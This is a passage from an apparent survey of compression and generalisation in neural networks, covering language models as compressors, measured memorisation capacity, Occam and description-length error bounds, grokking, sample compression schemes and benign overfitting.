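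The most extreme reduction occurs in the last hidden layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers that already made no errors on the training set. The activity for all training images of one class shrank towards a single point. The points for different classes spread out until every pair was equally far apart, so that three classes would form an equilateral triangle and ten classes would span nine dimensions. The classifier ended up choosing the class with the nearest point. The researchers called this pattern neural collapse.

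Neural collapse is the extreme case of clustering, in which the last layer keeps almost nothing about a training image except its label. It describes the training images, so by itself it is not evidence of generalisation. A lookup table also collapses them perfectly. Testing on new images shows whether the network grouped the training images by real structure in the data.

### An experiment in which a narrow layer was necessary

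A recent experiment appears to contradict the i-RevNet result. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, conclude that a bottleneck layer is necessary for a certain kind of generalisation. Their data come from six systems, each described by three numbers that change over time according to fixed equations. For each time series, they placed the three-dimensional path in a ten-dimensional space at a random orientation and added noise. The network receives ten numbers at each moment and must predict the next ten.

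The input first enters a reservoir, a network of 500 units with fixed random connections. A trainable layer, the bottleneck, reduces the 500 values to a few, and a final linear step turns those into the prediction. Gradient descent trains the bottleneck, and the ridge regression formula sets the final step. The training data were random orientations of three of the systems.

Without the bottleneck, the final step worked directly on the 500 reservoir values. That network fitted its training data but failed on new orientations of the same systems and on the three systems it had not been trained on. With the bottleneck, the network succeeded on both, with about equally small errors. But it could not continue a series using its own predictions as input.

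Errors fell as the bottleneck widened to 10 values and rose slightly beyond that. Three values would not be enough because the final step is linear and the same for every series, so from three values it can only produce points in a single three-dimensional flat space. Series in different orientations lie in different flat spaces, which together span all ten dimensions.

The learned representation nevertheless had low rank, with three directions accounting for nearly all its variation. These directions closely matched the true state of the system. By the same argument, this can only hold for one series at a time. The network found the low-dimensional structure in each series even though the width of the layer did not force it to.

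The bottleneck also did little to restrict the network. It has width 10, the same as the input, so it compresses only the 500 reservoir values. The bottleneck and the final step are both linear, so together they multiply those values by a 10 × 500 weight matrix. Any matrix of that size can be split into a 10 × 500 matrix followed by a 10 × 10 one, so the network can compute the same functions with or without the bottleneck.

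The difference must lie in how training chose the weights. The bottleneck is the only part of the network that learns by gradient descent, so removing it removes both the narrowing and all learning of a representation. Widening the layer beyond 10 did little harm, which also suggests that learning mattered more than narrowness. The bottleneck was "necessary" in the sense that this network, with this training method, failed without its one learned layer. In their discussion, Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether a network could generalise in the same way without a compressed representation.

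They also calculated the bottleneck quantity during training, with β = 1 and assuming all variables are Gaussian. It rose and then fell, while the prediction error fell throughout. They connect the turning point with grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The final value was lower in networks that scored higher on their separate measure of emergence, which compares how well the learned representation predicts its own future with how well the individual reservoir units do.

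## Language models as lossy compressors

Some researchers describe a language model as a lossless compressor of text, and others describe it as a lossy one. Both are correct, because the model alone is lossy but becomes lossless when combined with a file that records whatever it failed to predict.

### Turning predictions into a code

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to compress the text. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps the part for the actual first token. It then divides that part in the same way for the second token, and repeats this until the end of the text. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole text.

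Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The final interval is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1 wide. Writing down a number inside it takes log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, plus less than two bits of overhead for the whole text. The decoder runs the same model, divides the interval in the same way and reads off the tokens one at a time.

Better predictions leave a wider final interval and so a shorter code. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that language models are trained to minimise the length of this code. They used several models to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia and compared the results with those of two standard compression programs.

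| Compressor | Compressed size, as a share of the original | Same, counting the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 (used by 7zip) | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

The last column matters because nobody can decode the file without the model. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla is 140 times the size of the text. If both compression rates stayed the same, Chinchilla with its weights included would beat LZMA2 only on collections larger than about 950 billion bytes. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) also notes that, strictly speaking, the compressed size should include the weights.

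If the compressed size doesn't include the weights, a model can compress text well by storing it in them. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so memorisation may partly explain its 8.3% compression rate. The small transformer trained on the first tenth of the test text.

Images give a cleaner test, because Chinchilla trained mainly on text. It compressed patches of greyscale photographs to less than half their original size, smaller than PNG did. The small transformer more than doubled the size of the same patches, so a model that compresses one source well may not compress another.

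### The weights as a store of text

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) describes an open Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 32 bits per weight, the model takes up 256 billion bits, or 0.017 bits per training token.

An exact copy of the text would take far more space than the model's weights. Chinchilla compresses Wikipedia to about 2.7 bits per token, if a token averages four bytes. At that rate, the 15 trillion tokens would compress to about 5 terabytes, whereas the weights would take up 32 gigabytes. Even if every bit in the weights stored text, they could hold only about 0.6% of it.

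The weights correspond to the straight line in the first section, and the file corresponds to the plus or minus signs. Together they reproduce the text exactly. Developers release only the weights, which can reproduce most of the training text only approximately. Conklin argues from these sizes that a language model has to forget, and that forgetting is why it can handle new prompts.

The sizes prove only the first part of that argument. A badly trained model with 8 billion weights is just as lossy as a good one of the same size, but its predictions are worse.

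### How many bits a weight can hold

Training may not be able to use all 32 bits of a weight. To find out how many it can use, Morris and colleagues trained models on strings of random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. *Does Your Model Generalize or Memorize*, a summary of the experiments, reports that they used between 16,000 and 4 million strings of 64 tokens each.

Suppose each string consists of 64 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a list of 2,048. An exact description of one string then takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and on average no model can do better on new strings. If a trained model's probabilities give a code of only 104 bits for one of its training strings, the other 600 bits must be stored in the weights. The sum of these savings over all the training strings is the total the model has memorised.

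As the number of strings grew, this total rose and then levelled off. Morris and colleagues measured this plateau in networks of 16 sizes, from 80,000 to 6.9 million weights. The plateau averaged 3.5 bits per weight when the networks were trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision raised the capacity by only 9%. The largest network stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 of the 704-bit strings.

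At an estimated capacity of 3.6 bits per weight, the 8-billion-weight model could store about 0.002 bits per training token, less than a thousandth of what an exact copy needs.

This capacity is not the same for every model, however. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok* (2026) used a similar procedure with random labels on its own family of transformers and found about 0.78 bits per weight in 96 training runs. It reports its measured maxima as what the networks achieved, not as upper limits for the architecture. The 3.6 figure may also underestimate what better training could store. The conclusion about the 8-billion-weight model still holds, because even 32 bits per weight would be far too few.

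### When memorising gives way to generalising

Real text has patterns, so a model may compress a training passage well just because it has learned English. To separate this from memorisation, Morris and colleagues use a reference model, a larger network trained on much more text. If the reference model encodes a passage in 200 bits and the smaller model encodes it in 150, they count the 50-bit difference as unintended memorisation. If the smaller model takes 230 bits, they count none.

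The models memorised real text until their capacity was full. With more data than that, unintended memorisation fell and the models began to learn general patterns. Test error showed double descent, rising and then falling again, at about the point where the data outgrew the models' capacity.

This is good evidence that limited capacity can push a model from storing examples to finding patterns. It does not show that limited capacity is necessary, because Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers and Bonnaire and colleagues' diffusion models generalised despite having enough capacity to memorise their training sets.

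Memorisation also varies a lot around the average. A model with an average of 0.002 spare bits per token could store a few passages word for word and almost nothing specific about the rest. Huang et al. (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, report that how much of a set of texts a model memorises is linearly related to an estimate of that set's entropy. So memorisation depends on the text as well as on the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern language models have trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average passage was part of it.

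### Estimating the information in a language model

Conklin and colleagues apply the information bottleneck to the representations inside a language model rather than to its weights. For each token it reads, a language model computes a long list of numbers at every layer. They estimate how much these lists reveal about the text before and after that token, in four steps:

- Scale each list to length 1, which keeps its direction and discards its size.
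- Compare that direction with 100 random reference directions, and convert the similarities into 100 probabilities, with higher ones for closer directions.
- Average these probabilities over all the tokens in the sample and calculate the entropy of the result, as a fraction of the maximum possible.
- Repeat this separately for each input token, such as every occurrence of "the", and subtract the average entropy of these groups from the overall entropy.

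The difference, averaged over the layers, is the input information, I(X;Z). Grouping the lists by the tokens that follow gives the output information, I(Y;Z).

Ideally, X would be everything the model has read so far, but a passage of several hundred tokens almost never occurs twice, so there would be nothing to group. Conklin and colleagues therefore back off to short contexts, a standard technique in older language models. They group by the current token alone, or by the last two, three or four tokens, and use the same number of following tokens for Y. They sampled 10,000 passages of at most 512 tokens each from C4, a large crawl of the web.

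### Two phases in training, and the models that skip the second

Conklin and colleagues applied this method to OLMo2, a family of open models with published snapshots from different stages of training. In the model with 7 billion weights, input and output information both rose at first. As the loss began to flatten, input information fell while output information held steady when they grouped by single tokens, but both fell when they used groups of three or four tokens. They suggest that compressing one without the other is hard with these longer groups because longer stretches of preceding and following text look much alike.

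The 32-billion-weight model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-weight model completed the first phase but never compressed much. Its measurements wavered and slowly drifted away from the line where input and output information are equal, which Conklin and colleagues treat as the limit of optimal compression.

They attribute this to size, suggesting that a model needs a certain number of weights to compress a given amount of data. Results from two other model families, Pythia and SmolLM2, fit this explanation less neatly. The table lists five of the models in order of training tokens per weight.

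| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 0.3 trillion | 43 | Still gaining information |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.3 trillion | 214 | Compresses |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 4 trillion | 570 | Compresses |
| OLMo2, 1 billion | 4 trillion | 4,000 | Drifts away from the limit |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 11 trillion | 6,500 | Compresses, but does not approach the limit |

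Conklin and colleagues think that the larger Pythia model is undertrained and that the smaller one had little enough data to compress. This fits the table, but five models is a small sample, and they proposed the explanation after seeing the results.

The bottom two rows do not fit well with the idea that limited capacity forces a model to compress its representations. These models have the least capacity per training token, so their weights must record the training text with the most loss. Yet their representations stay further from the limit of optimal compression than those of the larger OLMo2 models. Conklin and colleagues describe the SmolLM2 models as competitive for their size, so a language model can apparently predict well without coming close to that limit.

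### Forty-seven models and six benchmarks

They then calculated input information, output information and the ratio of output to input for 47 finished models from six families, and compared these values with each model's average score on six benchmarks covering science, mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and show how similar the order of the models is on two measures.

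| Measure | Correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Input information | −0.38 |
| Output information | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Output divided by input | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Models that hold less information about individual tokens tend to score better, but the relationship is weak. The ratio is more closely related to performance and accounts for about a quarter of the variation in rank. It correlates with performance in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not in following instructions, where the correlation is 0.07.

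The lack of a correlation between ability and output information is odd. A model needs information about the following text to predict it, so a good measure of that information should rise with ability. The estimates may miss much of the information the models encode, perhaps because they cover no more than four tokens on each side.

Larger models usually score better and, at least in the OLMo2 family, devote less of their information to individual tokens, so size could explain the link between the ratio and the scores. Conklin and colleagues also calculated partial correlations that adjust for the number of weights, but the table shows the unadjusted figures. Adjusting for size does not remove the effect of better training data or methods, which could improve both the ratio and the scores. Models from one family also share much of their design, so the 47 models are not independent tests.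 To show that compression itself helps, researchers would have to change it while holding the rest of the training fixed.

### How close to the limit the models are

Conklin and colleagues report that the models end up close to optimal compression, with a ratio near 1 between the information they carry about X and about Y. The limit that defines optimal compression comes from the rule that a representation computed from X alone cannot carry more information about Y than about X. They acknowledge that this limit is generally looser than the true one. They tried to calculate the true limit numerically, but the calculation began to fail with vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. A model with no information about either X or Y would also meet the looser limit.

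Short contexts cause another problem for the rule. Each list of numbers depends on everything the model has read, up to 512 tokens, but X contains at most the last four tokens. A name that appeared ten tokens ago can help predict the next token without revealing anything about the current one. The output information could therefore exceed the input information, so the line is not a strict limit for these estimates. Some of the four-token estimates crossed it, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data and the models' closeness to the line.

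The estimator affects the results too. As the last section explained, the exact information in a network without noise does not fall during training. The fall here is in the information that remains after blurring each list, which has 5,120 numbers in the largest OLMo2 model, into 100 directions. Using 50 reference directions instead of 100 changed the estimates, but the information still rose and then fell. It did the same with two other sources of text. The rise and fall is therefore more trustworthy than any particular estimate of the distance from the limit.

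*Compression Hacking* (2025) finds that distortions in the geometry of a model's representations affect measures of compression. Three measures revised to adjust for these distortions had rank correlations above 0.9 with the models' general abilities, much higher than the original measure. How well compression seems to predict ability therefore depends heavily on how compression is measured.

### What a model keeps

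The strongest predictor in the table of correlations is preference information, which is not a measure of compression. Conklin and colleagues estimated it using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which human raters had preferred, and measured how well the model's representations distinguish the two. They conclude that which information a model keeps matters, as well as how efficiently it compresses. Part of the correlation may arise because raters often preferred the more accurate answer, so the measure partly tests whether a model can recognise correct answers. In the Llama family, models that had been further trained to follow instructions held more preference information than those that had not. In the Gemma family, this was clear only for the newest release.

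*From tokens to thoughts* describes human concepts as a form of compression that has to preserve meaning, and examines whether language models balance compression and meaning in a similar way. A person who thinks of robins and blue jays as birds ignores the differences between them but can still infer that a new bird probably flies. A model that grouped robins with bats and blue jays with moths could use just as few categories and still be right that the animals fly, but it would be worse at predicting which of them lay eggs or have feathers.

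## Short descriptions of a model and bounds on its error

If a model has a short enough description, its error on new data is almost certainly close to its error on the training data. This is a stronger result than the correlations between compression and benchmark scores in the last section, which cannot show that compression makes a model predict well. The bound holds for any kind of model, and its proof has two steps.

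### The Occam bound

Suppose someone chooses a classifier before seeing any data and then tests it on n independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how misleading the test can be. The probability that the true error rate exceeds the observed one by t or more is at most

exp(−2nt²)

With a million examples, the probability of a difference of 0.01 or more is at most e^(−200).

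Training violates the assumption that the model is chosen before the data is seen. A learner that searches through billions of models may find one that fits the examples by luck, so the proof has to cover every model the learner could have chosen. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The proof therefore gives each model only a share of δ, so that the total risk of failure stays below δ.

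A code sets the shares. Before seeing the data, one fixes a way to write every model as a string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10 and 11 satisfy this rule. In any such prefix code, the sum of 2^(−L) over all the strings, where L is a string's length, is at most 1 (here ½ + ¼ + ¼). Each model can therefore have the share δ·2^(−L). Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to this share and solving for t gives the Occam bound, named after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

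test error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

With n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, a model that takes 10,000 bits to describe has a gap of at most about 0.06. A model with ten million 32-bit weights takes 320 million bits, and the formula gives 10.5. An error rate can never exceed 1, so this bound is useless, or "vacuous" as theorists call it. The bound is below 1 only if the description is shorter than about 2.9 bits per training example.

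The bound also implies that a network that memorises noise must have a long description. A network that fits a million random yes-or-no labels has a training error of 0 and a test error of ½, so with 95% confidence its description has at least about 720,000 bits in any code fixed in advance. A long description does not show that a model has memorised noise, and the ten-million-weight network may predict very well, because the Occam bound gives a sufficient condition for generalising, not a necessary one.

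### Shortening the description of a trained network

A trained network rarely needs all 32 bits of each weight. In 2018 Arora and others added random noise at one layer of trained networks and found that the later layers shrank it, so the output barely changed. Weights that can vary without much effect need only a rough description. If a weight lies between −1 and 1 and any value within a range of width 0.25 would do, 3 bits are enough to specify it.

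Also in 2018, Zhou and others applied standard compression methods to image classifiers. They pruned the networks, setting most weights to zero, and quantised the remaining weights, rounding them to a few permitted values. This gave the first error bound better than guessing for a realistic network on ImageNet. They also found that networks that overfit more took more bits to describe.

In 2022 Lotfi and others restricted the training itself by writing the trained weights as θ₀ + Pw, where θ₀ is the random starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of numbers. Training adjusts only w. The decoder can regenerate θ₀ and P from a random seed, so the description consists mostly of w.

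The table applies these ideas to an imaginary network with ten million weights, again with a million examples and δ = 0.05.

| Description | Bits | Largest gap allowed by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight, 32 bits each | 320 million | 10.5 |
| Every weight, 3 bits each | 30 million | 3.2 |
| 1% of weights kept, 3 bits each, plus their positions | 1.1 million | 0.62 |
| 1,000 numbers in w, 3 bits each | 3,000 | 0.03 |

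Shortening a model's description usually raises its training error, so the best guarantee comes from balancing the two. Pruning and rounding are lossy, so the guarantee covers only the compressed network and not the original, which may well predict better.

### Guarantees for language models

A language model's loss in bits per token has no upper limit, because the model can give the true next token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Hoeffding's inequality requires a bounded loss, so researchers bound it by mixing the model's probabilities with a small share spread evenly over the vocabulary.

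The first non-vacuous bounds for language models treated each document as one example. These bounds applied to models compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) treated each token as an example instead, which gave them far more examples. Tokens in a document depend on each other, so the researchers replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows each step of a sequence to depend on the earlier ones. They then computed bounds for published versions of the LLaMA2 models with weights rounded to about 2 bits, using a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens.

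| Model | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Bound on share of next tokens predicted wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The larger models fit the text better but have worse bounds. At exactly 2 bits per weight, the square root in the bound is about 0.06 for the smallest model and 0.20 for the largest. The bound multiplies this square root by the range of possible losses, which is about 18 bits if a tenth of the probability is spread evenly over the vocabulary. This adds 1.2 bits to the training loss for the smallest model and 3.6 for the largest. The ranking reflects how many bits it takes to describe each model and is not evidence that the smaller one predicts better.

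These guarantees also cover only the other words that could have followed the passages in the sample, not new passages. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the next word is usually quite uncertain, so a model cannot do well on this measure by copying the sample. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the quantity they bound had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks.

Lotfi and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on number sequences, some produced by short formulas and some random, and then rounded the weights more and more coarsely. The models lost the ability to recall the random sequences much faster than the structured ones. Lossy compression of the weights removed memorised details before patterns, as the claim about noise would predict, although the sequences were artificial.

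*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds a model's error using the number of internal features it uses, rather than the number of weights it has. The bound for GPT-2 Small is 14.84 bits, slightly better than the 15.62 bits for guessing. It requires 200,000 calibration samples, and with 32,000 it is no better than guessing. Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 7.61 bits for a model of the same size.

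The tightest recent results avoid describing the whole model. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) studied a language model with 4 billion weights that is trained further on problems whose answers a program can check. Because the base model is fixed before this training, the decoder already has it, and the description needs to cover only the change. They limited the change to 3,984 numbers and rounded each to one of five levels.

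The last column of the table follows from their version of the bound at 95% confidence. It includes about 2 percentage points to allow for sampling error, because they measured accuracy on a sample of 4,096 problems.

| Task | Training problems | Bits describing the change | Largest drop in accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 points |
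| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 points |

The guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's measured accuracy in all four areas. The guarantee requires the base model to be independent of the training problems. Public problem collections often end up in the text used to train base models, and any overlap would weaken the guarantee.

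To find these compact updates, Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher with a much larger update, then trained a student with a 3,984-number update to imitate it. When they trained the compact update directly on the problems instead, the bounds were 15% lower on average. Compression improved the guarantee but made the predictions worse, with the student reaching 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy.

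### Minimum description length

The Occam bound favours a model that fits the training data and has a short description. The minimum description length principle, which Rissanen proposed in 1978, combines the same two quantities in one sum:

total length = bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data with the model's help

Under this principle, the best model is the one with the smallest total. A lookup table makes the second part zero, but the table is as long as the data, so it saves nothing. Adding a bit to the model is worthwhile only if it shortens the second part by more than a bit. Like the straight line and its leftover errors, the two parts together reproduce the data exactly, so a learner can follow this principle without discarding anything.

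The total depends on how one measures the model. The shortest possible description length is the model's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. No general method can compute this length, but the combined size of a compressed copy of the model and its decompressor is an upper bound. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) points out that a poor measure can miss regularities that a network's weights cannot encode efficiently. It proves that transformers have measures of description length nearly as good as Kolmogorov complexity, up to an additive constant.

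### Grokking and the complexity of weights

In grokking, a network memorises its training data long before it generalises, so researchers can track description length through each phase. Test accuracy often reaches 100% in the second phase.

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, trained small transformers on arithmetic that wraps around at 113, such as 100 + 20 = 7. Each operation has 12,769 possible questions, and the training set contained 20% or 30% of them.

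Compressing the raw weight files showed almost no change during training, because leftover noise from the random starting weights and from training dominates them. DeMoss and colleagues therefore used lossy compression, and defined distortion by the network's behaviour instead of by the size of the changes to its weights. They simplified the network in two ways:

- They rounded all the weights to multiples of some step size.
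- They replaced each weight matrix, where this saved space, with one of lower rank, which keeps only its strongest directions.

A search program tried many combinations of settings and kept the smallest compressed file for which the loss changed by less than a limit ε. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simple compression.

In networks trained with regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, the compressed size rose while they memorised and fell as they began to generalise. Networks without regularisation stayed at high complexity and never generalised. The rise and fall appeared at several values of ε. Adding both a penalty that pushed the weight matrices towards low rank and noise in the weights gave the most compressible networks, which also generalised.

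This is better evidence than a correlation across finished models, because the researchers changed the regularisation themselves. Still, regularisation may help in other ways, and the compressed size may fall because the model has found the rule. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) also finds that measures of complexity drop as networks generalise, and presents its explanation as a hypothesis that fits the observations.

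DeMoss and colleagues found the Occam bound vacuous for every network, so it cannot explain these results. With 2,554 training questions, the bound is below 1 only if the network can be described in fewer than about 7,400 bits, less than a kilobyte.

The noise in this experiment was also in the weights, not the data, since every training equation was correct. The successful networks discarded their separate record of each answer, which the rule made unnecessary.

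### Measuring description length during training

Yang and colleagues conclude that compression implies generalisation under certain conditions. They measure the description length of a network's weights without writing the weights down.

A sender and a receiver both have the training images, the network design and the training procedure, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the network on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode or decode the next block.

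Suppose there are 1,000 labels in ten classes. The first 100 take 3.32 bits each, because the network has not been trained yet. After training on those, the network might encode the next 400 in 1.5 bits each, and after training on all 500, it might encode the last 500 in 0.8 bits each, for a total of about 1,330 bits. If the final network could encode all 1,000 labels in 50 bits, the difference, called the prequential regret, is about 1,280 bits. The receiver can repeat the training on the decoded labels to obtain the final weights, so the regret can be used as the description length of the weights.

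Yang and colleagues prove that, on average, the regret is at least the length of a description of the weights, in a code that gives short strings to weights that training often produces. The proof assumes that many different sets of labels lead to the same weights. Changing one label usually changes the weights slightly, so this assumption probably holds only if the weights are rounded. Yang and colleagues cannot check it directly, and acknowledge that it fails when a network underfits or memorises strongly.

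Their bounds on test error give no information as stated, whatever the regret. The proof includes the division of the examples into training and test sets in the description of the model, and this takes too many bits. Ten examples can be divided into two sets of five in 252 ways, and the bound for training without randomness excludes only outcomes that a random division would produce with probability below (δ/2)/252. But if a model is right on five of the ten examples and wrong on the other five, a random division puts all five errors in the test set with probability 1/252, which is above that threshold, so the bound never excludes a test error of 100%. The same holds for sets of any size, and for the bound that covers randomised training.

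In experiments on 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss, compared with only 0.25 for an estimate of the information in the weights. The regret's correlation was similarly strong for 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100. However, the regret consists mostly of losses on labels that the network had not yet trained on, so it partly measures, directly, how well the network generalises during training. A high correlation would therefore be likely even if compression played no causal role.

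### Whether learning implies compression

The results so far show that short descriptions lead to good predictions. In 1986, Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether good predictions also imply short descriptions. They used sample compression schemes, in which a learner keeps a few of its training examples and rebuilds a rule from them.

Suppose the true rule labels a point in the plane "yes" if it lies inside a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides. A compressor keeps at most four "yes" examples: the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest. The receiver draws the smallest such rectangle that contains them. This rectangle contains every "yes" example in the sample and none of the "no" examples, so the receiver can recover all the labels.

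Littlestone and Warmuth proved that such a scheme guarantees generalisation. The four examples determine the rule, so the other examples act as a fresh test of it. A million examples contain about 4 × 10²² sets of four, so naming one set takes about 75 bits. A union bound over all these sets shows, with 95% confidence, that the rule's error rate on new points is at most 55 in a million. The stored examples locate the sides of the rectangle exactly, even if the sides' coordinates have endless decimal expansions that cannot be written out in full.

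The converse question involves the VC dimension, d, of a family of rules, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For these rectangles, d is 4. A family of yes-or-no rules is learnable from a limited number of examples exactly when d is finite. Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether every such family has a compression scheme whose size depends only on d. Floyd and Warmuth (1995), in *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, asked whether a fixed multiple of d examples is always enough.

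Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*, answered the first question by constructing a scheme for every such family, whose size grows exponentially with d. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (November 2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, reduced the size to roughly d², up to logarithmic factors. A system of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof.

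Their compressor stores some examples without labels and a smaller number with labels. The unlabelled examples divide the family into cells of rules that agree on all of these examples. The receiver takes the rule from each cell that comes first in an order fixed in advance. It then uses the labelled examples to weight the chosen rules, lowering the weight of rules that get them wrong. The rebuilt rule is a weighted majority vote of the chosen rules, and it matches every label in the original sample.

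The result describes how the size grows and is not a practical method. The constants in the proof give a limit of more than two billion stored examples even for d = 1. Chernikov (2026), in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*, proves that the rebuilt rule can always belong to the original family, but the size is again exponential in d. Chernikov notes that Floyd and Warmuth's question is still open.

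These theorems are the closest thing to a proof that learning requires compression, but they do not show that a learner must discard noise in its inputs. The scheme stores whole examples, including all the sensor grain in a photograph, and recovers the labels of the other examples exactly. The theorems also show only that a scheme exists for the family, and a training algorithm need not use it.

They are also of little use for large networks. Zhang and colleagues' network with 103,072 weights can match any labels on the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, so its VC dimension d is at least 50,000. A scheme that may keep d² examples could therefore keep the whole training set.

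The basic scheme assumes that some rule in the family fits every label. If some labels are wrong, the compressor can first find the rule that makes the fewest errors on the sample, then discard the wrong labels by applying the scheme only to the examples that rule gets right. The rebuilt rule makes no more errors on the sample than that best rule.

The converse also fails outside yes-or-no problems, where a learnable family need not have a compression scheme of fixed size. Cai and colleagues cite a proof by Pabbaraju that for some learnable families with infinitely many possible labels, the number of stored examples must grow almost as fast as the logarithm of the sample size.

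### The dataset as a code for its source

*Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression* treats a dataset as a compressed message about its source and the learner as the decoder. To apply coding theory, Sugiyama and Uchida divide the possible inputs into regions. Some regions are selected at random, the sampler encodes them by collecting labelled examples from them, and the learner's error in those regions is the distortion.

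Recording n examples from k regions at b bits each gives a rate of bn/k bits per region. Sugiyama and Uchida prove that, for a given learning algorithm, as k grows, the lowest rate that keeps the average error within a limit equals the smallest mutual information between a region and its data that meets that limit. They assume that learning from many regions together is at least as efficient as learning from each one separately.

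The lower bounds on the error and on the number of examples needed, which apply to a finite number of regions, include one term that measures how strongly the algorithm overfits and another that measures how badly its built-in preferences match the task. These bounds hold for the best possible sampling strategy, so they apply even if the learner can choose which examples to have labelled.

A simpler calculation shows why such limits exist. If 1,024 yes-or-no rules are equally likely, identifying the right one takes 10 bits of information. Each label gives at most one bit, so no learner can be certain of the rule after fewer than 10 labels. A learner that tolerates some error may need fewer.

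## When fitting noise is harmless and when memorising is required

The Occam bound gives only a weak guarantee, or none, for a model that reproduces noisy answers exactly. But some of these models predict nearly as well as any model could, and for some problems every accurate learner must store details of individual examples. These results are the strongest objections to the claim that a learner must discard noise.

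### Double descent

Suppose a learner fits a linear model to 100 examples whose answers contain noise of variance 1. Each example has p independent Gaussian features of equal variance. When p is below 100, the learner uses the least-squares fit. When p is above 100, infinitely many weight settings fit every answer exactly, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution. The table gives the average squared error that noise in the training answers adds to predictions on new examples.

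| Features | Extra error from the noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

With exactly 100 features, only one setting of the weights fits, and those weights are often very large. With more features, many settings fit, and the one with the smallest weights harms generalisation less.

In a full learning problem, test error first falls as the model picks up the pattern, then rises to a peak where the model can only just fit every answer, and then falls again. Researchers call this double descent. Belkin and others made it well known in 2019, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces it back at least to work by Opper and others in 1989. It also occurs in random forests, which average many decision trees.

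The table does not include the signal. The 100 examples span only 100 of the 1,000 directions in feature space, so if the pattern depends equally on all 1,000 features, the minimum-norm solution captures about a tenth of the signal. Fitting noise is harmless only if some features vary more than others.

### Hiding noise in weak directions

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions under which the minimum-norm solution can fit every noisy training label and still predict almost as well as the best linear rule. Whether this benign overfitting occurs depends on how the variance of the inputs is divided among directions.

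Suppose there are 1,000 examples. Each answer is the sum of ten strong features, each with variance 1, plus noise of variance 1. Each example also has many weak features that don't affect the answer and whose variances add up to 10. The table gives approximate errors for the solution that fits all 1,000 answers exactly.

| Weak features | Variance of each | Error beyond the unavoidable noise |
|---|---|---|
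| 2,000 | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.021 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.012 |

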